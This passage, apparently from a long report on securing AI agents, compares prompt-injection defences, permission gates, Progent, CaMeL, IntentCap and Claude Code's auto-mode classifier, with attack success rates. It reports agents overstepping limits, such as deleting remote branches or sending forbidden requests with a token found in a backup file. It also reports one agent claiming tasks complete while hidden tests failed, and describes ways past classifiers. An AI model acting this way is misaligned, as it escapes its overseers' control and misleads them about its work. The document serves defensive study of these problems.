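| September 2026 | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | Content probes and an action classifier |

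The August 2025 result is the least informative about any particular safeguard. Anthropic's announcement lists site permissions, confirmations, better instructions to the model, blocked categories and early classifiers, but doesn't say how much each contributed to the fall in the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic ran every test in an autonomous mode that asked for few approvals, so ordinary site prompts probably contributed little. The baseline is also unclear, because the text describes it as having no safety measures while a chart caption mentions "previous safety mitigations". On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as instructions in a tab's title, the new measures reduced the success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

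In November 2025 Anthropic tested its safeguards against an attacker program that tried and combined many known techniques. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 7.6% with the launch safeguards, a difference that chance alone could explain given roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each figure. The newer safeguards reduced the rate to 1.4%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better classifiers, which scan incoming content for planted instructions, and to a better response when they find some. It doesn't mention any change to the site lists.

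The newest figure on the safety page is "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8. It matches a result Anthropic published in July 2026, in which one of 1,290 attempts succeeded with two safeguards turned on. Probes, which are classifiers trained to detect planted instructions, examined what the agent read, and another classifier examined each action before the agent took it. Without these safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded.

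These percentages don't form a single trend, because the attacks, models and settings changed from test to test. For example, in November 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's best safeguards at the time. In August 2026, Anthropic tried stronger attacks on the same model, with what appear to be the same safeguards, and 16.7% succeeded. Anthropic had also changed the grader and the model's reasoning setting, but the most likely explanation for most of the difference is that safeguards built around known attacks did little against better ones.

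None of the tests isolates the effect of a site list. The later ones could hardly do so, because in July and September 2026 Anthropic deliberately chose environments in which the agent always encountered the planted text. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model resists an attack, but it can't measure the benefit of a restriction that keeps the agent away from the page. Measuring that would require running the same model through the same browsing tasks with and without the site list, and counting both how often the agent encountered hostile text and how often it obeyed.

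The zeros also need some caution. Anthropic's September test took attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and applied them to newer ones. No successes in 110 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of 2% or 3% of similar scenarios, and an attacker who could practise against the current safeguards might do better. For a coding test in the same document, the security company Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios as before. With probes on, its success rate against Opus 5 was 18.21%, compared with 0.39% for the earlier attacker. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, since it trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, but the gap shows that a rate near zero can depend on the attacker as much as on the defence.

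### Willison's objection

Willison (2025) responded to Anthropic's announcement *Piloting Claude for Chrome* in a post of the same name, calling 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Two days earlier he had written that he expected the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed". He praised Anthropic's openness about the risks but couldn't imagine releasing such a product without completely reliable protection.

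An 11.2% success rate can still do a lot of harm, because an attacker can send one email to many people. If a thousand agents read it and 11.2% obey, the attacker reaches about 112 accounts. At 0.08%, the attacker would expect to reach about one. These rates are averages over many attacks, and an attacker would choose the message that worked best, so the actual rates could be higher.

Anthropic's later results largely answer the complaint about the rate, at least for the attacks it has tried. The August 2026 test used harder attacks than the previous one, and with both safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Fable 5. In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted without comment a statement by Anthropic's Boris Cherny that Opus 5 was very hard to attack in this way, which doesn't show that Willison changed his mind. The results still fall short of the complete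 reliability he asked for. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the zero attack success rate for Opus 5 depends on the added safeguards, and that OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved.

Willison also doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about these risks. This is the stronger objection to per-site permission, and the attack tests don't address it. Users must decide whether they trust a website, but the danger may come from a message that someone posts there later. Anthropic's move to automatic approval spares users many of these decisions by having a classifier judge each action. The improvement since 2025 therefore offers little support for site prompts, and the main reason to limit sites is to keep the agent out of accounts that the task doesn't need.

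## How do rules on types of action work, and what do they miss?

A rule on types of action can let a browser agent read mail but not send it, which stops the agent from forwarding a confidential message. A list of permitted websites can't do this once the agent has access to the mail site. Coding agents apply the same kind of rule to commands, so an agent can run a project's tests, for example, but not publish its code.

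### Tools, commands and confirmations

The most cautious rule gives an agent only tools that read. An agent that answers questions about a program needs to open and search files, and it can't damage them if it has no tool for changing them. It could still leak information, because even fetching a web page sends the requested address to whoever runs the site.

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) presents AgentWarden, a system that fits the list of tools to the task. It sorts each session into one of six task types. A session that summarises documents gets 4 tools instead of the 15 that the open-source agent OpenClaw offers by default. AgentWarden also always blocks a short list of tools, including the one that runs shell commands. In a test with 500 tasks, it stopped all 70 attempts to use the shell tool.

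AgentWarden did much worse on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that uses planted text to misdirect agents working with simulated bank, office, chat and travel accounts. There it reduced the share of successful attacks only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in the text that tools return, while AgentWarden checks the agent's calls. But an agent that obeys planted text still has to make a call to do harm. The harmful calls presumably used ordinary tools, such as those that send money or mail, which a list of dangerous tools doesn't include.

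Coding agents do much of their work through one tool, the command line, so developers also write rules on the text of each command. Codex users can let commands that begin with certain words, called a prefix, run without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrow prefixes such as "cargo test", which runs a Rust program's tests. It advises against broad ones such as "python" or "curl", because allowing them can remove the boundary the review is meant to guard.

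Python runs whatever program it is given, so a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" also allows the agent to delete files, read passwords and contact other computers, as far as the sandbox and the user's account permit. A user who is tired of prompts can easily grant this permission without realising how much it covers.

Even a specific-looking command can have effects its name doesn't suggest. The Unix program "find" normally searches for files, but it has an option that deletes whatever it finds. "cargo test" runs the test code in the project folder, which a coding agent can usually edit, so the permitted command can run code the agent wrote itself. Allowing only narrow command prefixes does reduce accidents, but most of the protection against a hijacked agent has to come from the sandbox.

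Lists of refused commands have the opposite weakness. If a rule blocks the standard deletion command, the agent can still delete files with "find", Python or any other program that can delete them. The list would have to include every way to achieve the same effect, and new software keeps adding more.

Confirmation rules suit purchases and messages because users often can't undo them. Confirming gives the user a chance to notice a wrong price or recipient first. But the rule requires confirmation for every message, even one the user has just dictated, whereas a classifier that reads the whole request could let that one through. Frequent prompts encourage careless approval. Codex can also use a tool's annotations, the labels supplied with it, to decide whether the tool needs approval. A wrong label then produces a wrong decision every time.

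### KAIJU's execution condition

More precise rules also examine a call's arguments, such as the file to delete or the person to pay. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, reduce the decision to four values, none of which the model can set:

- **Scope** is the list of tools the agent may use. It can also put a cap on the impact of each tool.
- **Impact** is a number that the tool's developer assigns: 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The same tool can have a different impact for different arguments.
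- **Intent** is the highest impact allowed for the current task. Whoever starts the task sets it, so a scheduled job might run at 0 and a person's request at 1. Despite the name, no model infers it from the request.
- **Clearance** is a yes or no from an outside service that knows who may use a particular resource.

A call runs only if it meets all three parts of this condition:

tool ∈ scope, and impact ≤ min(intent, cap), and clearance = allow

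In the example requests below, every tool is in scope. The refused deletion at intent 1 comes from Guerin and Guerin, and the other rows apply the same condition.

| Request | Impact | Intent | Cap | Clearance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read a file | 0 | 1 | 2 | Allow | Runs, since 0 ≤ 1 |
| Delete a temporary file | 2 | 1 | 2 | Not consulted | Refused, since 2 > 1 |
| Delete it after the user raises intent to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Allow | Runs, since 2 ≤ 2 |
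| Delete it at intent 2 with a tool capped at 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Not consulted | Refused, since 2 > 1 |
| Delete a protected file at intent 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Deny | Refused by the outside service |

The numbers limit how much damage a call can do but don't indicate whether it is the right call. If sending mail has an impact of 1, an agent working at intent 1 can send the quarterly report to Marta when it should go to Maria. A clearance service could check recipients, but KAIJU leaves the hard part of the problem to others, who would have to build the service and decide who may receive what.

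KAIJU also hides its refusals from the model. A blocked call looks like any other failed call, so a hijacked model can't use refusals to work out where the limits are. The drawback, which Guerin and Guerin don't discuss, is that KAIJU may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do what the gate has just blocked, because it automatically asks a model for a replacement when a call fails. The replacement can be a different tool or different arguments. It has to pass the same gate, but the gate rates the impact of shell commands by matching their text against patterns, and a differently worded command might get a lower rating. By contrast, when Codex's reviewer denies an action, OpenAI tells the agent that the action was denied and that it must not pursue the same outcome by a workaround.

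Guerin and Guerin report that the gate adds less than a millisecond to each call. Their experiments measured speed, completion and answer quality, but none involved an attack, so the case for KAIJU's security rests on its design.

### Progent's rules on arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies rules to the arguments of tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions. For example, a rule can allow posting to Slack only if the recipient is "alice". Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows.

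Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's words before the agent reads anything else. Those words often don't show which tools the agent will need. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, which requires three more tools.

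The model then proposes new rules, and a program called a solver compares them with the old ones. If the old rules already allowed every call that the new ones allow, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. For example, when the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent restricts messages to that name. Any other change, such as adding the three extra tools, is an expansion and needs approval. Later, one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this text leads the model to propose a rule that permits sending email, that rule would be an expansion, and the approver could refuse it.

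On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, a similar test, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo expanded what the agent was allowed to do, so a human would rarely have been asked to approve one.

In these tests, Shi and colleagues accepted every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the low attack rates came from the rules the model drafted. The initial rules, without updates, reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. A careful human reviewer reduced it to zero. The result with automatic approval is encouraging, since real users approve most prompts, and attacks aimed at the rule updates raised the rate only slightly. But most of the measured protection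 depended on a language model's judgement, which carries no guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hand-written policies have a similar weakness, because Progent's guarantees hold only if the policy is correct and complete.

Shi and colleagues left two of AgentDojo's attacks out of their results. Both persuade the agent to book a different, legitimate hotel, and Progent isn't designed to stop an attack that uses only permissions the task needs. They argue that even a person couldn't detect these two. That may be true of the hotel attacks, but a person could detect some of the many other attacks that use only permissions the task needs.

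### CaMeL's fixed program

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it does this. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short Python program that carries out the task. It never reads the emails, files or web pages involved. To get information from one of these, the program passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which can return an answer but can't use tools.

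Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The program reads the file, has the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number, and makes one payment. Text planted in the file can't add a second payment, because the program contains only one. But the planted text could still change the account number that the quarantined model returns.

To deal with this, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and can apply a policy before each tool call. A policy might refuse any account number that came from an untrusted file. If a new supplier's account number appears only in the bill, the agent then couldn't pay without asking. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that some features of Python also make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

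Guerin and Guerin report that CaMeL achieves provable guarantees on 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. These guarantees apply to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that they can fail when one CaMeL agent includes untrusted text in the instructions it gives another.

### The right tool with the wrong value

AgentDojo suits both systems because an agent can plan most of its tasks in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it finds. The paper introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. For example, a shop's checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, which is an outside instruction the agent should follow. The new tasks take about 7 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and give the agent more tools.

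CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks because its program is fixed before the agent opens any pages. Progent's completion rate also fell sharply, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for a larger set of tools.

Their attacks, like AgentDojo's, mostly try to give the agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that corrupt the task already under way. In one of its 90 cases, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a false claim, for instance that company policy adds a $175 repair cost. If the agent believes the claim, it uses the refund tool, as it should, but pays $1,074.99.

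A rule that permits the refund tool can't prevent this. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, notes that an expected payment call can likewise send money to the wrong account. Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks on five models with several defences, including ARGUS, which allows an action only if the request or apparently normal evidence supports it.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
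| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent made very little difference to security and prevented about a fifth of the ordinary work. For the two models Zhang and colleagues examined in detail, it blocked 8 of the 116 corrupted calls that the agents attempted. All 8 broke a rule on arguments, and the list of permitted tools blocked none. These results are consistent with the 1.0% on AgentDojo, because the new benchmark consists entirely of attacks that Progent was never meant to stop. However, they show that the AgentDojo figure is a poor guide to how well Progent stops other attacks.

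CaMeL's low attack rate overstates how well it protects the agent, because the agent completed only 13.3% of its tasks and so rarely got as far as paying a refund. Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies and decided which fields to trust, so a different set-up might have completed more tasks. Better models might also help. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents and found that it tended to lose less useful work with more capable models.

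### IntentCap and the source of each value

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a check should accept each important argument only from a source authorized to set it. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system that works on this principle.

In their example, a user selects two PDFs and asks an agent to extract the tables, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue (a report or request that developers post for discussion) in a named code repository. The PDFs have to influence the spreadsheets and may influence the text of the issue, but they should not influence which repository receives it. Hidden text in one PDF could redirect the issue by naming a different repository. A rule that allows the agent to create issues wouldn't catch the change, and neither would a list of permitted domains if both repositories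 are on the same code-hosting site. The same mistake can happen without an attacker if the agent misreads a table heading as the repository's name.

IntentCap divides everything the agent reads into four sources, and each source may fill only certain fields of an action:

| Source | What it may supply | In the PDF task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's request | Goal, selected objects, destinations, approvals | The two PDFs and the repository |
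| Workflow instructions | The steps of the procedure | Extract, save, report |
| Tool descriptions | How to call a tool | The form of a request to create an issue |
| Results from tools and files | Observed values | The contents of the tables |

A language model uses these sources to draft a lease, a short-lived permission for one action. The lease for the issue contains the repository's name and a pointer to the words in the user's request that supplied that name. The text of the issue may come from the PDFs. The lease expires once the agent has used it to create one issue.

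A fixed program then checks the lease. If the model has copied the repository's name from the PDF, nothing in the user's request supports it, and the program refuses the action before it runs. The model can draft a narrower permission than the user gave but never a wider one. An attacker who manipulates the model therefore can't gain a new destination, provided IntentCap has labelled the sources correctly. It labels them mainly by position, treating the user's messages as the user's request and anything a tool returns as a result. When a user pastes a document into the chat, the text's origin is ambiguous, and IntentCap doesn't let it set destinations or approvals.

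Zheng and colleagues tested the checker on 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and it accepted no unsafe action. In a separate test, it covered all 3,813 harmless actions. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. Its ability to refuse unsafe actions therefore depended mostly on keeping the sources separate.

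The test replayed recorded actions, so no live agent or attacker could respond to the checker's decisions. Zheng and colleagues left three tasks for future work: full runs with an agent, attacks designed to fool the labelling or the drafting of leases, and measurements of delay. The zero mainly shows that the checker applies its rule correctly to known cases. Progent also did well on known cases, before Zhang and colleagues tried attacks of a different kind.

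The refund case would probably be difficult for IntentCap too. The order record and the buyer's evidence both reach the agent as tool results, so the four labels alone don't separate them. The user's request would have to identify the order record as the source of the amount in a form the checker could use. IntentCap also doesn't check the content of fields that a document is allowed to fill, so a PDF with false figures would produce an issue with false figures in the right repository.

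### Written rules and an enforced gate

Many developers rely on a much simpler method, a file of written rules that the agent reads when it starts work. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared such a file with an enforced gate. The 278-word file included rules on handling money and passwords. Four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked on small programming projects with the file, with no file, or with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off their permission prompts and scored the finished code with tests that the agents couldn't see.

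Three of the agents were also tested in four situations that could lead them to cross a boundary. In the first, a service rejected a request while a forbidden alternative was available. In the second, the agent could use a destructive shortcut to get past an expired password. In the third, planted text contained a request for a secret token, and in the fourth, a project file contained a recommendation for a made-up software package. For each of these tasks, the rules file included a line about the relevant boundary. The gate was a filter that didn't use a model. It sat in front of the simulated service, blocked a fixed list of requests, and covered the first three boundaries.

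Agents tried to cross in 5 of the 90 steps that ran behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked every one. In one attempt, the agent sent seven forbidden requests in a row, at least one with an administrator's token it had found in a backup file.

The study was supposed to test whether written rules reduce crossings when no gate is present, but an error in Dhuri's run script prevented this. At the three boundaries with a gate, the script always kept the gate in place for agents with the rules file and agents with no file. Only agents with the neutral file ran without the gate, and their forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The study therefore doesn't show how often agents with the rules file would have got through without a gate.

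The samples were also small, with 15 runs per boundary in each condition. Dhuri had set 20 in advance as the minimum for a verdict, so the difference between 3 attempts and 2 means nothing. The rules may have had an effect in one case. In all 5 runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, no such token reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt. If that result holds up in a larger study, written rules are worth having, even though they can't replace a gate.

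The rules file did have one clear drawback. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The file required certain operations to carry an identifier that prevents the same request from taking effect twice. It also required agents to implement exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI added the identifier to operations whose tasks hadn't mentioned it, so the hidden tests, which never supplied one, failed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

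Codex CLI's reading of the rule was defensible, and Dhuri accepts that the rule could have been written better. The loss came from only 6 of 12 projects, each run once per condition, so its size is uncertain. But people will often leave conflicts like this in such files, and agents will resolve them differently.

The gate doesn't depend on how an agent interprets a sentence. It blocked every attempt because Dhuri had built the boundaries and could list the forbidden requests in advance. A harmful request that wasn't on the list would have gone through.

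## How does an intent classifier decide whether the user authorised an action?

An intent classifier can block a harmful action that nobody listed in advance. When auto mode launched on 24 March 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a separate model that checks whether each action "matches what you asked for" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

The classifier has to separate actions the user authorised from actions that only seem to serve the user's goal. Anthropic designed auto mode to prevent incidents such as one in which a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, which can exist on both the user's computer and a shared server. Claude listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was related to the request, but the user may have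 meant only the branches on their own computer.

### From a tool call to a verdict

Claude Code first checks each tool call against the user's fixed rules. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder then go ahead without the classifier, because they change nothing or make changes the user can review later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

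Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules still apply, so a permitted command with a destructive option can run without review. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which adds some delay.

In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier makes up to two passes. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision on whether to block the action, made without any reasoning and with instructions to lean towards blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same text with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. The server can reuse most of its work from the first pass because only that instruction has changed.

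The reasoning check reviews only the actions that the fast check flagged. It can lower the false-positive rate by clearing some of them, but it can't catch an unauthorised action that the fast check let through, so adding it can't lower the false-negative rate and may raise it.

### Block rules, exceptions and explicit requests

Part of the classifier's prompt explains how to work out what an action would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands together, they count as one action.

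The classifier then applies four levels of rules:

1. Hard blocks, such as the one on sending secrets outside, apply even if the user asks for the action.
2. Soft blocks cover actions that are dangerous but sometimes wanted, such as deploying to production or force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared repository.
3. Exceptions clear some soft blocks for routine work, such as installing packages that the project already lists.
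4. An explicit request from the user clears the remaining soft blocks.

An explicit request authorises an action only if the user names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, while "force-push this branch" does. According to Anthropic, even "you can force-push" leaves the block in place, because it doesn't specify the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so a second force-push needs a second approval. The classifier should also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to fix it.

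Users can also tighten the limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude thinks the reason for it has passed. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, so it is lost if Claude Code removes the message when condensing a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction the user needs to guarantee.

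Many of these judgements depend on what counts as outside the trusted environment. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the servers configured for its repository. It would block an upload to a company's own storage until someone adds that storage to the settings. These entries are plain sentences, written as if to a new engineer, so they are easy to write, but a model has to interpret them.

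Claude can also delegate part of a task to a second agent, which then gets its instructions from Claude instead of the user. A classifier that reviewed only the second agent's work would mistake those instructions for the user's and treat everything in them as authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the second agent starts, each action the agent takes, and the full record of its work at the end. If the final review finds a problem, Claude still receives the results, with a warning attached.

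### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. Claude can then continue, so a false alarm doesn't end a long task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead.

Nobody is available to answer in an unattended session. In March 2026, Anthropic said Claude Code would end such a session once it reached the limit. According to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. This gives a persistent agent more chances to find a way past the classifier.

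Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a usable answer. This is safe, but it means a block doesn't always reflect a judgement. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such failures in other reviewers in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for a structured review of 160 requests, it gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of them. Forcing its output into a fixed format eliminated these failures. Before the fix, the model had blocked all 80 forbidden requests in the original test, but 58 of those blocks were formatting failures. A high block rate is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer understands permissions.

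### What the classifier doesn't receive

Claude Code removes the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls before sending a request to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, the pending action and earlier tool calls other than simple lookups.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent's justifications can't influence the decision. An agent about to delete a server might write that the user had implicitly approved it, or that the server certainly belonged to the agent, and a classifier that read this might accept it. Removing tool results keeps text planted in a web page or file away from the classifier. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier only has to recognise that the user never asked for the passwords to be sent.

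The agent still reads any text an attacker has planted in tool results, so a separate detector scans those results first and adds a warning to anything suspicious. To succeed, the attacker has to get past this detector, mislead the agent, and then get it to propose an action that the classifier accepts.

When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and tool results, it became worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because the longer transcript was harder to follow and gave the agent's account more influence. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested. Keeping the user's messages is therefore a compromise, because they give the classifier evidence of consent that it sometimes misreads.

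Without tool results, the classifier can't check where an address or a job number came from, as with the two Kellers. It also can't use the agent's lookup to find out whether a repository is public. If a command deletes a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the classifier can't see the variable's value, it blocks the command because it can't tell what would be deleted. Claude can try again with the folder's full name.

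Anthropic has begun to supply some of these facts from a source the agent doesn't control. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the state of the repository and passes the result to the classifier. This approach works when Anthropic knows in advance which fact matters.

Commands are harder to judge when their text may not reveal their effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears a project's temporary build files and rebuilds the project. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The classifier can judge a script the agent has just written, but it doesn't receive the contents of a script that already existed.

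Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. The test used Claude Code with a different agent model and with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier, so these aren't the error rates of Anthropic's product. The results do show that a classifier can miss many harmful actions when it lacks the evidence needed to recognise them.

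More conversation didn't supply that evidence, and mostly made the reviewer more likely to block commands. In a separate test on the same tasks, Wu and colleagues gave one reviewer model only the command, then the full dialogue, including tool results. With the full dialogue, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, down from 44.1%, but the reviewer wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, up from 52.0%.

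Their solution, Caper, runs each command in a copy of the workspace without network access and reports the effects to the reviewer. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. With the full dialogue and this report, the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A malicious script might still detect the test environment or delay its damage, and neither benchmark Wu and colleagues used includes an attacker who adapts to Caper. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a simpler approach for the company's coding agent, in which the classifier can open files before it decides, such as the script a command would run. This would help much less with a compiled program than with an ordinary script.

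### Error rates on Anthropic's three test sets

Anthropic tested the original version of auto mode, which used its Sonnet 4.6 model, on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 tool calls from its employees' normal work. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to steal data, many of them disguised.

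| | Harmless actions blocked, normal work | Dangerous actions missed, real overeager | Dangerous actions missed, synthetic data theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check cleared about 95% of the false alarms. It also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the fast check had correctly flagged, and about 4% of the data-theft attempts. It may have cleared a larger share of the overeager actions because they usually have a plausible reason, while it is hard to find one for sending a company's passwords to an unknown server.

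The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use, but it comes from only 52 cases. It corresponds to 9 misses. A standard 95% interval for a proportion this small, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p = 9/52, the sample size n = 52 and z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.173 + 0.037 ± 0.109) / 1.074

This gives a range from about 9% to 30%. The same calculation for data theft gives a narrower range, about 4% to 7%, because that test had 1,000 cases.

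The interval accounts only for chance. Somebody noticed each of the 52 actions, and actions that nobody noticed may be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast check and to choose what text the classifier should receive, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new cases. The 6.6% can't be a simple count, since 3 misses in 52 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

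### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose 10,000 actions reach the classifier and 10 of them are dangerous. At the measured rates, it would block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4%) and miss about 2 of the 10 dangerous ones (17%). Only about 8 of the roughly 48 blocked actions would be dangerous. Across the interval, the number of misses could range from about 1 to 3.

The fast check alone would raise about 850 false alarms and probably miss one dangerous action or none. Adding the reasoning check removes about 810 of those false alarms but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. That is a good trade if the action deletes a scratch file but a terrible one if it deletes a customer database, and the miss rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

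The example assumes that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. If the true figure were one in 10,000, the classifier would still raise about 40 false alarms, and at most one of its blocks would prevent any harm. A user who saw this might reasonably conclude that the classifier was useless, even though it might soon prevent something serious.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but says it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. That seems fair, although few users are that careful. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

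### Reading too much into the user's consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but accepted something in the conversation that resembled permission without checking whether it covered that action. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

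People often infer, correctly, that a request covers steps it doesn't mention. Someone who asks a colleague to tidy up a proposal usually doesn't want a question about every step. Whether to infer permission depends on how much damage the action could do, which the user may not have considered. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that fixed the problem without drawbacks that outweighed the benefits. Its current rule that users must name the dangerous detail is stricter as written, but a model still has to decide whether they have named it.

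In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests they wrote so that the goal was clear but the target, the acceptable damage or the level of risk wasn't specified. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised.

Part of that failure came from actions the classifier never received. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip review. When the usual command for a task wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

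Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also tested the version available in early April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the rules and the model since. The classifier often missed dangerous actions and often blocked harmless ones, which suggests that it couldn't reliably tell where the user's authority ended. If it had only been too lenient, it would have blocked few harmless actions.

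Reviewers do much better when someone has written the permission down. Jing and colleagues created 50 scenarios that kept an operation the same and changed only the evidence that someone had authorised it. A refund, for instance, might be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden after the company withdraws it. On the 160 test cases, two of the eight reviewers made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard, which checks for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, presumably because operations like refunds aren't harmful in themselves.

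Jing and colleagues also tested the models on 1,215 requests from formal access-control policies. The larger Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Safeguard, an OpenAI model that judges requests against a written policy, had made no errors on the first test but wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests in this one. Requiring both models to agree removed the one wrong approval but rejected another 171 permitted requests. None of these tests covered auto mode itself, but they suggest that the main difficulty lies in interpreting vague requests more than in applying clear permissions.

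### OpenAI's Auto-review

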